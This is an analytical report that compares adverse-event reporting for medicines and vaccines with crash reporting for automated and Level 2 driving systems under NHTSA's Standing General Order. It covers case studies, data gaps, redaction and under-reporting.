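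Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the drug and their natural hormone. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia. There had been three such cases among patients on epoetin in the previous decade. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues count 13 in France alone between 1998 and 2000, 12 of them in patients taking Eprex (*Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy*, 2004). Cases peaked in 2001 in the worst-affected European countries and in 2002 in Canada. In December 2002, European authorities ruled out injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with kidney disease.

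Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005) describe the search for the cause in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*. Several of them worked for the maker, Johnson & Johnson. Investigators found no irregularities in the production of the drug or the filled syringes that could explain the cases. However, a chemical analysis revealed unexpected compounds in syringes with uncoated rubber stoppers. Polysorbate 80 was apparently drawing them out of the rubber. In mice, the compounds strengthened the immune response to a test protein. Eprex syringes had contained rubber stoppers since 1994, but albumin had not drawn out these compounds. The likely cause was therefore the new ingredient's effect on the old stoppers, which a check of either one alone could have missed.

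The maker had introduced coated stoppers for some doses in 2001, so the researchers could compare syringes with and without them. The table covers patients with kidney disease from 1989 to April 2004. The first row adds together the study's figures for injections into a vein and under the skin.

| Eprex exposure | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forms, by either route | 201 | 2,116,068 | 0.95 |
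| All forms, under the skin | 201 | 1,244,970 | 1.61 |
| Polysorbate 80, uncoated stopper, under the skin | 182 | 530,991 | 3.43 |
| Polysorbate 80, coated stopper, under the skin | 1 | 43,659 | 0.23 |

Pooling all the data would have given a rate just over a quarter of the rate in the suspect syringes. The coated group had only one case, so the comparison between stoppers is imprecise. The estimated ratio between the two rates is 15, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 594. Poor records added to the uncertainty. For 46 of the 182 cases, the researchers had to infer from what was on sale in the country that the patient had used a syringe, and they could not classify another 12. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes a rival explanation, that the formulation without albumin was less stable in the heat.

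The restriction was made about four years after the change, and the comparison of stoppers about seven years after it. Patients benefited before the explanation was settled. Bennett and colleagues found that incidence fell by 83% after doctors and suppliers stored and handled the drug better and changed how patients received it.

The name of the active substance would have been an even worse guide than the brand. For 2001 to 2003, Bennett and colleagues estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for Eprex without albumin and 0.2 for Epogen, another formulation of epoetin alfa.

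### Missing batch numbers

EU rules now require reports of suspected reactions to biologics to identify the brand name and the batch number, which marks one production run. Most reports lack the batch number. *Traceability of Biologics in The Netherlands* (Klein, Scholl and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,523 Dutch reports from 2009 to 2014 and found an identifiable brand name in 76% and a batch number in 5%. Earlier studies had found batch numbers in 8.6% of reports on biologics in the Italian database and 21.1% in the EU's. The Dutch figures did not visibly improve after the new legislation took effect in 2013.

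A survey of hospital pharmacists helps to explain why. A legal duty to report batch numbers achieves little if the people reporting cannot easily find them, and none of the 34 pharmacists who replied said that their hospital routinely entered the numbers in its main pharmacy, medication or patient records. All of them recorded batch numbers when preparing medicines, but only pharmacy staff could see those records. So hospital pharmacists gave a batch number in 36% of their own reports, while hospital doctors and nurses gave one in only 1.5% of theirs (13 of 866). The pharmacists' most common complaint was that staff could not scan the batch number because barcodes did not contain it.

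Too many names can also cause trouble. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* describes a synthetic version of the bone drug teriparatide that has eleven brand names across Europe. The rule on brand and batch does not cover it, because it is synthetic. Reports about it could be split among eleven names, with too few under each to attract attention.

### A new flu vaccine every year

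Seasonal influenza vaccines are a closer match for software releases. Manufacturers update the strains in the vaccine as the circulating viruses change, and millions of people receive the new formulation within months.

In 2010 young children in Australia began having seizures brought on by fever (febrile convulsions) after their flu vaccination. Doctors in Western Australian emergency departments raised the alarm, and on 23 April the authorities suspended the programme for young children. Li-Kim-Moy and Booy (2015), in *The manufacturing process should remain the focus for severe febrile reactions*, report that investigators linked 99 seizures to the vaccines. The brand was recorded in only 66 cases, all involving vaccines made by the company CSL. In Western Australia, CSL's vaccines had led to 62 seizures in 14,096 doses, or 4.4 per 1,000. Another brand had led to none in 4,720 doses. By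 the rule of three, that brand's rate was probably below 0.64 per 1,000, so the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination*, Clothier, Lawrie and colleagues (2019) went back to the records for the state of Victoria to see whether the reports could have shown this sooner. Fever appeared in 7 of 95 flu vaccine reports in 2009 and in 217 of 317 in 2010. A weekly comparison with reports on other vaccines would have flagged the problem by 28 March, 15 days before the clinicians' alert and 26 days before the suspension. Comparing the flu vaccines with one another then pointed to CSL's Fluvax. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes detection easier, but the same method raised only one other alert for fever or allergy in ten years, apart from a known allergy signal in 2015.

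Their results also show that pooling across years can raise or lower a ratio. In the third week of reporting, adding earlier years to the comparison raised the 2010 fever ratio from 2.1 to 3.6 and lowered the 2015 allergy ratio from 4.1 to 2.4.

Once again, finding the cause took years. Tests by the Australian regulator found normal potency and no contamination that could explain the fevers, and CSL had still not established a cause in 2012. In 2014 the company's researchers blamed a combination of new virus strains, viral fragments left over from manufacturing, and the sensitivity of some children. Li-Kim-Moy and Booy put more weight on the manufacturing process. In a 2009 US trial, 37.1% of the youngest children had a fever after their first dose of CSL's vaccine, compared with 13.6% for a competitor's, though those results were not published until 2014. The CSL vaccine in that trial contained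 one of the two strains the company blamed. But two other trials of CSL vaccines, with neither strain, had found fever in up to 39.5% and 28.6% of children this young, when 6–8% was typical for other makers' vaccines. A long-standing problem with CSL's vaccines may have become dangerous when the strains changed. To see both the problem and the change, an analyst has to compare each brand with others from the same season and with its own versions from other seasons.

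Australia has kept flu vaccines under extra surveillance since then, according to *Allergic adverse events following 2015 seasonal influenza vaccine, Victoria, Australia*. The United States also monitors each season separately. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination* describes monitoring of 206,174 young children in the 2010–11 season, which found more febrile seizures within a day of vaccination. The risk was highest, at 5.9 times the comparison rate, when children received a pneumococcal vaccine at the same time. The signal did not return in the following seasons. Analysts could have missed the signal if they had pooled several years or failed to record the second vaccine.

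### Where software differs

Annual surveillance of flu vaccines works partly because the vaccine changes only once a year, on a known schedule, so each formulation reaches a great many people before it is replaced. When a vaccine causes a febrile seizure, the seizure usually occurs within a day or so. Driving software, however, may change every few weeks, perhaps before a version has had its first serious crash.

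Batch numbers are also an imperfect model for version numbers. Batches of a medicine are supposed to be the same, so a difference between them points to a manufacturing fault, but versions of driving software are supposed to differ. A bad batch affects only the patients who receive it. Copies of a software version are identical, so a fault is present in every car that runs that version and can do harm across the whole fleet at once. However, the developer can withdraw a faulty version remotely, which is impossible with a medicine that has already been injected.

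Finding the cause of a problem is also different. The Eprex investigators could examine the stabiliser, the stopper and the syringe, and test suspected causes in mice. Retraining may change millions of numbers in a model at once, few of which an engineer could interpret. However, engineers can run the old and new versions through the same recorded scene as often as they like, while doctors cannot give the same patient both formulations under identical conditions.

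A car can automatically store its software version with every mile and every crash, whereas a hospital needs a nurse or a barcode to capture a batch number. The car's developer can therefore have nearly complete records. Outsiders have much less information, because US crash data come without matching mileage and companies can ask the regulator to redact the software version.

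## Collecting incident reports on automated driving and on medicines

The developer of a driverless fleet can find crashes in its own logs, but regulators and the public depend mostly on reports. In the United States, the main reports on automated driving are filed under the Standing General Order (SGO), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, first issued in 2021. Before that, the agency received quarterly "early warning" reports from carmakers. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that these were inadequate because they covered a death or injury only if someone had already alleged a defect, and because they did not identify cars with an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system.

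### Who reports what, and when

The order applied to 106 named companies in May 2026, including carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and fleet operators. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, so if a robotaxi brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide, the operator may have to report the collision.

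The crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. At 65 mph a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the human may have been driving for some distance before the impact. NHTSA chose a wide window because handing over control takes time and a driver may be confused about whether the system is still on.

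The reporting thresholds differ between the two kinds of system.

| Most serious result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
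| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including motorcyclists. The five days start when the company has notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the notice. Monthly reports are due by the 15th of the following month, as are updates to five-day reports when the company learns something new, such as the severity of an injury. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

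These thresholds make it misleading to compare Waymo's total with Tesla's. If a robotaxi and a car using a Level 2 system each run into the back of a van, causing $3,000 of damage but no injuries, airbag deployments or tow-aways, only the robotaxi's crash enters the data.

### What the third amendment removed

The current version of the order, which took effect on 16 June 2025, replaced a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes with the five-day one. To meet the old deadline, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA's follow-up often began several days later. The agency added that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

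Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or update old reports at fixed intervals when they have no new information. When a carmaker and a software developer both know of a crash, one report is enough unless their information differs. NHTSA had found that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes made it unclear whether a crash was new.

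Companies also no longer have to report Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the most serious result, or minor ADS crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car. The agency wanted to filter out the many incidents in which someone bumps into a stationary robotaxi. It estimates that all the changes together cut the paperwork by 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

Excluding minor bumps weakens monitoring. Cars running a version that brakes for no reason are likely to be hit from behind, and light bumps may reveal the problem before a serious crash does. NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but says more severe cases must still be reported. The exclusion may be narrow in practice. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's trade association, told NHTSA that even a small bump could easily cost more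 than $1,000 on a car with ADS sensors.

The change in thresholds also means that crash counts from before and after it are not directly comparable. To compare Level 2 crashes in 2024 and 2026, an analyst first has to remove the 2024 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away.

### Report counts and the 2026 renewal

NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on ADSs. These are planning estimates, but the agency wrote in May 2026 that the Level 2 figure was consistent with the number it was receiving. Far more cars have a Level 2 system than an ADS, but the ADS total is higher because it includes 2,615 monthly reports of crashes that companies would not have to report for a Level 2 system.

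Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports that Tesla filed 236 Level 2 crash reports in July 2026, up from 135 in March and the most it had ever filed in a month. That is about three quarters of the 309 reports a month that NHTSA expects from all 43 companies reporting on such systems. Without the number of miles driven using these systems over the same period, neither the rise nor Tesla's share of the total shows that its software is dangerous.

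NHTSA needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to keep collecting the reports. The Act lets people ignore a federal request for information that has not been approved. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had last approved the collection in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA invited comments on a renewal in March 2026 and received fourteen, most of them supportive. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, backed the renewal in a draft of its comments and called the order NHTSA's primary structured source of timely, mandatory incident data.

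NHTSA kept the order unchanged and asked OMB to approve the information collection for another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (26 May 2026). The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA also plans to write it into permanent regulations, which would give the public another chance to propose changes.

### Gaps in the data

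Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding crashes worth investigating, and its investigators can ask for mileage later. This works when a single crash is alarming in itself, but less well when a regression makes an ordinary kind of crash twice as common, because the agency may need the mileage to notice the problem.

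Manufacturers also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. Some receive data from the car almost immediately after a crash. Others wait for a customer to contact them, and the customer may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit consumer organisation, gives an example from a federal investigation of Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise. Ford's cars sent data for evaluating the system, but the company had not designed this link to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later, when investigators called. A brand with better data links may therefore look more dangerous than its rivals because it learns of more of its own crashes. The number of unreported crashes needs to be estimated separately.

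One crash can take up several rows in the data, because each update to a report creates a new row and two companies may report the same crash if they know different things about it. To count crashes, an analyst should keep only the latest version of each report and then group reports by the field "Same Incident ID". NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that this identifier can be missing or wrong when other details, such as the vehicle identification number, are missing or wrong.

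Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential:

- the name of the system's version
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work
- the narrative, a written description of the crash

For the first two, the company can hide the whole answer by ticking a box. In the narrative, it has to bracket the text it wants to hide. It must justify each request, but the information stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel decides.

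When the version is hidden, the date is little help in linking a crash to a release, because NHTSA publishes only the month and year. Tesla issued a release on 20 October 2026, for example, so an outsider cannot tell whether a crash dated October 2026 came before or after it.

Lambert found that Tesla had redacted all three fields for each of its four fatal crashes in July 2026, although the company had confirmed that the system was engaged. Lambert identified the crashes by matching the remaining details to public reports. State police said that a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged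 in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same investigation.

A system can count as "engaged" in a crash even if its software did not cause the crash or was no longer driving at the moment of impact. The narrative could help readers judge the software's role, so redacting it makes it harder to blame or clear the system.

### Burden and confidentiality

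The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to the order in its current form mainly because of the work it creates. NHTSA allows two hours per report, but the Alliance points out that a company must first review every crash it hears about to decide whether to report it. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules. Not all of these involved cars with driver assistance, but such systems are spreading, and by model year 2025 a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel was available in roughly half of new vehicles.

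The Alliance wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports, arguing that the agency would still have consumer complaints and early-warning data. For crashes that would still have to be reported, it proposes a window of five seconds instead of thirty, as in an international regulation on driver assistance. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations and that a much shorter window would make trends harder to compare.

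The evidence favours keeping the Level 2 reports. The early-warning data cannot replace the SGO reports because they do not identify which cars have these systems. Crash records also already miss many software errors because a supervising driver stops them from causing crashes. The Alliance is right that crash counts without mileage are of limited use for comparison, but it does not recommend collecting mileage.

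The Alliance's comments do not defend redaction. The argument for it rests on federal law, which protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. NHTSA says it cannot release protected information even to state governments. A detailed narrative might help a competitor by revealing how a system detects objects or decides when to hand over control.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues for a strong presumption that the facts of a crash on a public road are public. It also wants NHTSA to close the gap that the Ford case exposed by requiring any company that can receive data from its cars to use that ability to find reportable crashes.

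NHTSA could partly solve the problem with the version field by publishing an arbitrary code in place of the name. If every crash on one release had the same code, outsiders could group the crashes by version without learning anything about the software. NHTSA would have to assign the codes itself and define a version precisely, because the current form requires only a trade name or "other designator", which may cover many releases.

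### California, consumer complaints and AI incident databases

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test automated cars to report, within ten days, any collision involving property damage, injury or death, and it publishes the forms. Test companies also had to file annual counts of disengagements, when the system gave up control or a human took over, together with the miles driven. These counts were a poor measure of safety because a company could lower them by testing on easier roads. The department has since rewritten its rules to focus on events such as system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck in traffic. The rules apply to Levels 3 to 5, so these reports do not include crashes of cars using Tesla's supervised system, which is Level 2.

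NHTSA also takes complaints from the public. Owners can submit a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, and anyone who sees an automated car behave dangerously can report it online or by telephone. Complaints can cover events the SGO doesn't cover, such as a near miss or a car that blocks an ambulance. NHTSA uses them, along with police and media reports, to check whether companies are reporting the crashes they should. In 2026 it decided not to make companies report near misses because of the extra burden, so complaints remain one of the few ways the agency learns about near misses.

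General AI incident databases cover a much wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards. Both are useful for finding precedents and learning what kinds of failure have happened. Neither can be used to calculate crash rates, because journalists choose which events to cover. The first robotaxi collision in a city may produce fifty articles and the hundredth may produce none, even if the cars have become more dangerous.

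### How medicine reporting compares

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long collected reports on medicines in its Adverse Event Reporting System, FAERS. In 2026 it began combining this and other databases on one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Vaccines have a separate system, VAERS, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The European Medicines Agency runs EudraVigilance for the European Union. The table compares these three with the collections on automated driving and AI.

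| System | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Product identifier | Exposure data | Coding of events | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGO | Named companies | Crash above a threshold, with the system engaged within 30 seconds | 5 days or monthly | Make, model, year; version name unless redacted | None | Coded circumstances plus narrative | Data files with redactions |
| California collision reports | Companies with a state permit | Damage, injury or death | 10 days under the long-standing testing rule | Make, model, year | Miles, filed separately | Tick boxes plus narrative | Forms online |
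| NHTSA complaints | Anyone | Any safety concern | None | Make, model, year | None | Vehicle component | Searchable, with the complaint's text |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with review by editors | Harm or near-harm involving AI | None | Names of system and company, if known | None | Several taxonomies, unevenly applied | Open |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news | News of an AI incident or hazard | None | Names in the news story | None | Automatic categories | Open |
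| FAERS / AEMS | Manufacturers by law; professionals and patients by choice | Adverse event linked in time or by suspicion to a medicine | 15 days for manufacturers if serious and unexpected | Product or ingredient; lot number if given | None | MedDRA | Case data, mostly without narratives |
| VAERS | Manufacturers and, for certain events, health workers by law; anyone by choice | Adverse event after vaccination | 15 days for manufacturers if serious and unexpected | Vaccine, manufacturer, lot number if given | None | MedDRA | Case data with narratives |
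| EudraVigilance | Companies and national authorities, which pass on reports from professionals and patients | Suspected reaction | 15 days if serious, 90 if not | Product or substance; batch for biologics | None | MedDRA | Summaries and limited case details |

The three medical databases also lack exposure data, since none records how many people took the product without harm. Medicine regulators can get this information elsewhere, because manufacturers estimate patient numbers in periodic safety reports and health authorities count many of the vaccine doses given. A similar periodic report for cars, giving the miles driven on each version, would fill the largest gap in the SGO without lengthening the form for each crash.

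The SGO has a better trigger for reporting than the system for medicines. A doctor often has to suspect a medicine before thinking to report a reaction, so an unfamiliar reaction can go unrecognised. A car company must report a qualifying crash whether or not it thinks the software was at fault, so reporting doesn't depend on a judgement that the company has an interest in making in its own favour.

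The medical systems benefit from reports by independent sources, whereas every SGO report comes from a company with a commercial stake in the system, although NHTSA checks other sources. Confidentiality limits the public data in both fields, since the FDA also generally leaves narratives out of its public case data. VAERS, however, publishes descriptions of events after removing personal details, which shows that a system can protect a patient's identity without hiding what happened.

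### Why a coded vocabulary matters

The three medical systems use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), an international vocabulary with five levels, to group different words for the same event. If one patient reports a "heart attack", another a "coronary", and a doctor writes "MI", a computer that matches exact words would count three different events. With MedDRA, coders match the reporter's words to one of more than 80,000 lowest-level terms, each of which belongs to a preferred term, in this case "myocardial infarction". Above the preferred terms are two levels of broader groups and then 27 classes, such as cardiac disorders.

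Analysts can count reports coded with the MedDRA dictionary at the level of detail that suits their question. Narrow terms identify a specific reaction but may split related reports across several terms. Broad classes group more reports together, which can hide a rare reaction among common ones. MedDRA also has standard searches that collect terms from different parts of the dictionary that may point to the same condition. Coders still make mistakes and sometimes choose different terms for similar cases, so an investigator has to read the original reports before treating a cluster as real.

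Automated driving has no comparably detailed and widely used vocabulary. The SGO form has standard fields for circumstances such as the road surface, the car's movement before the crash and what it hit, but any software error mostly has to be described in the narrative. Suppose twelve reports on one system concern unnecessary braking. Four contain the phrase "phantom braking", three contain "slammed on the brakes", three contain "stopped for nothing" and two contain "hesitated". A search for any one of these phrases would find at most four of the reports. If all twelve had the same code, an analyst could find them together and compare their share of this system's reports with the share in other systems' reports.

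A useful coding vocabulary would record the car's behaviour separately from its consequences. Unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision in one case and a passenger's neck injury in another, and an analyst looking for a software fault needs to find both. The codes would also make redaction less damaging, since a company could redact details of its technology from the narrative while the code for "unnecessary braking" stayed public. The codes would have to stay the same across software versions, because a coding change could otherwise be mistaken for a change in how the car drives.

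In 2025 the OECD published a framework for reporting AI incidents in a common format. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including the kind of harm and the people affected. Such general categories help combine records from different countries and industries, but they are too broad to distinguish a car that brakes too late from one that drifts out of its lane.

### Reports from the people affected

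In 2025 Jessica Dai, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a mechanism called aggregated individual reporting. People who interact with a particular AI system report experiences that seem wrong to them, and analysts combine the reports over time to look for patterns no single person could see. For example, a cyclist who has a close pass with a robotaxi cannot know whether it was a fluke, but if forty cyclists report close passes at the same kind of junction, the developer and the regulator have something specific to check.

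For cars, such a mechanism could collect reports from people who have no relationship with the company, including pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. It would not depend on the company's telemetry or its definition of a problem, so it could reveal faults that the company's evaluation software misses.

Bystanders usually cannot tell which software version a car was running, or whether a privately owned Tesla was using its Level 2 system. Their reports would therefore need to record the time, place and, if possible, the number plate, so that the company could add the version and driving mode from its logs. The regulator would have to receive the original report first to prevent the company from quietly discarding awkward cases.

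The number of reports also depends on who knows about the reporting system and is willing to use it. A viral video may bring in hundreds of complaints about an old problem, while people who don't speak the local language or distrust the authorities may report very little. Reports from a neighbourhood might double after a local campaign even though the cars drive as before. Analysts can test for this by checking whether complaints about other companies' cars rose at the same time, and by looking for the alleged behaviour in the fleet's logs.

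## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

To allow for changes in how readily people report, an analyst needs to know roughly what share of incidents never reaches the database. There is much more evidence on under-reporting in medicine than in driving.

### How much goes missing in medicine

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. For each study, the review compared the number of reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection with the number reported to the relevant authority. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

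The range is too wide to turn such a figure into a multiplier. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents between five and six, and at 98% it represents 50. A regulator with 30 reports could not tell from this evidence whether 170 patients had suffered the reaction or 1,500.

Serious reactions are reported somewhat more often, though not consistently. In the general-practice studies that separated them, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports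 of 4% of them. Yet at one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

Some of this spread comes from how researchers count. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, studied a glaucoma eye drop made by their employer. Between January 2017 and July 2022, the company sold about 195 million daily doses and received spontaneous reports of 75 reactions, or 0.0038 per 10,000 doses. In Peru, it telephoned 246 patients three times over 60 days to ask about reactions. These patients described 94 reactions in 14,760 daily doses, or 64 per 10,000. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a reporting rate of 0.006%, or about one reaction in 17,000.

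That is a thousand times lower than Hazell and Shakir's median implies, probably because the calls picked up so many trivial complaints. All 94 reactions from the calls were mild, and 81% were eye irritation. The two rates also came from different countries, and patients may not have used every dose sold. The spontaneous reports were more useful for finding new harms, because people had mostly left out familiar reactions and reported surprising ones. The product information did not list 19 of the 75 reactions in these reports, compared with 3 of the 94 from the calls. An under-reporting rate therefore means little unless readers know which incidents should have been in the database.

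McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, used a method that depends less on trivial events. They estimated how many users of cholesterol-lowering statins in the US had needed hospital treatment for rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, by multiplying the rate of such cases by national statin use. They then compared this estimate with the number of cases reported to the FDA. The FDA had received reports of 5.0% of the estimated cases for atorvastatin, 14.2% for simvastatin and 31.2% for cerivastatin. At these rates, cerivastatin would have had about six times as many reports as atorvastatin even if both drugs had harmed the same number of patients.

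A low reporting rate also delays detection. If a new medicine harms 20 patients and each case has a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 29% chance that the regulator receives no reports.

### Why people do not report

In 1976 a researcher named Inman drew up a list, later known as the "seven deadly sins", of reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an expanded version to sort the findings of 65 studies. Ignorance, such as not knowing how to report or believing that only serious reactions count, appeared in 86% of the studies. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, appeared in 85%. Complacency, the belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market, appeared in 46%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion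 appeared in 45%.

These are percentages of studies. Among the people surveyed, an average of 38% gave ignorance as a reason for not reporting, and 33% gave lethargy. Little had changed since the group's previous review in 2009. The surveys may understate the problem, because none of the studies described the people who did not respond. Someone who ignores a questionnaire may well ignore a reporting form too.

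Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. In *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023), ignorance appeared as a reason in 10 of 13 studies. Better-educated patients were more likely to report in all three studies that found a link with education. A database built on voluntary reports may therefore contain too little about harm to less-educated patients.

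Training increases reporting, but the effect can fade. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's medical facility where reports rose dramatically during a training programme and returned to their old level after a year. An analyst who did not know about the training might have thought that harm itself had risen and then fallen.

Companies can also obscure a harm in the reports they do file. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) describes the case of the diet drug dexfenfluramine. Doctors already knew that it could cause high blood pressure in the lungs, but damage to heart valves was a new finding. Many of the company's reports listed the lung condition first and the valve damage second, possibly to play down the new problem.

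### Publicity and the age of the product

In a 1984 paper on anti-inflammatory painkillers in the United Kingdom, Weber claimed that reports of mild reactions declined, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant from year to year. Analysts often assume more broadly that reports about a medicine peak about two years after approval and then fall rapidly, a pattern called the "Weber effect". If this held generally, a fall in reports in a medicine's third year would not be evidence that it had become safer. British guidelines at the time of Weber's paper also asked prescribers to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which could have produced the same curve.

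In *The Weber Effect* (2014), Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues looked for the pattern in about 335,000 US reports on 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Report counts typically rose for three quarters and then levelled off. Of the 42 drugs with enough data for a formal test, only six showed a significant decline after the second year. The researchers had no figures for how many people took each drug, which weakens the result because reports per patient halve if use doubles while reports stay level. However, they cite an FDA study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* examined EU reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and found the effect for one of them. The Weber effect seems real for some medicines, but it is a poor default assumption.

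The evidence on publicity is also mixed. After a letter warned health professionals about cerivastatin, the share of its rhabdomyolysis cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0%, according to McAdams and colleagues. That increase alone would have multiplied the number of reports by 2.4.

Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, tested whether this happens generally, using 100 drugs that the FDA had issued alerts about. For 43 of them, they could compare the change in reports around the real alert with the change around a sham alert, a date five quarters earlier when nothing had happened. Over two quarters, reports rose by at least half for 7 drugs after the real alert and for 7 after the sham one. They concluded that alerts mostly do not stimulate reporting.

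Another result casts doubt on the control. For the specific reactions named in the alerts, the median change in reports over four quarters was a fall of 4.8% after real alerts and a rise of 59.3% after sham ones. The year after a sham alert was the year just before the real one, when rising reports may have prompted the FDA to act. This choice of date could make a real surge look normal. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that mined the database whose reliability was in question. The study is decent evidence that alerts do not always cause a surge, but an analyst would still be wise to check for one after any well-publicised warning.

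Changes in reporting rules can also affect the number of reports. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, attributes a rise in reports between 2017 and 2018 to EU legislation that required companies to forward non-serious cases. It suggests that reports fell between 2021 and 2022 because people were reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines instead. Lexchin notes that reports of serious reactions in the United States grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions between 1998 and 2005, but the counts alone cannot show how much of that growth was due to more harm.

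### Two fatal crashes that Ford did not know about

A car company's duty to report begins only when it has notice of a crash. Consumer Reports argues that this lets a manufacturer avoid reporting by saying it does not collect crash data, while it uses other data from the same cars for development.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, documented in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) how crashes can escape notice. On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E, travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia, hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. Both Fords were using BlueCruise in hands-free mode, and in both cases neither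 the driver nor the car braked.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a forum post and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB, although both cars had equipment for sending it data over the mobile network (telemetry). One data stream recorded how drivers used BlueCruise, but it did not include airbag deployments. The stream stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and contained nothing from the Philadelphia trip. A separate feature, 911 Assist, calls the emergency services after a crash. It made no call in San Antonio, probably because nobody had switched it on. It did call in Philadelphia, and Ford received some crash data, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was active. Neither source covered both BlueCruise use and crashes, so Ford could not tell from either that it had a crash to report.

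Ford therefore relies heavily on people to tell it about crashes. It filed 35 reports on Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, and the source for 16 of them was the driver or the driver's representative. The database lists telemetry as the source for only two, and according to the description of one of those, the driver told Ford about the crash.

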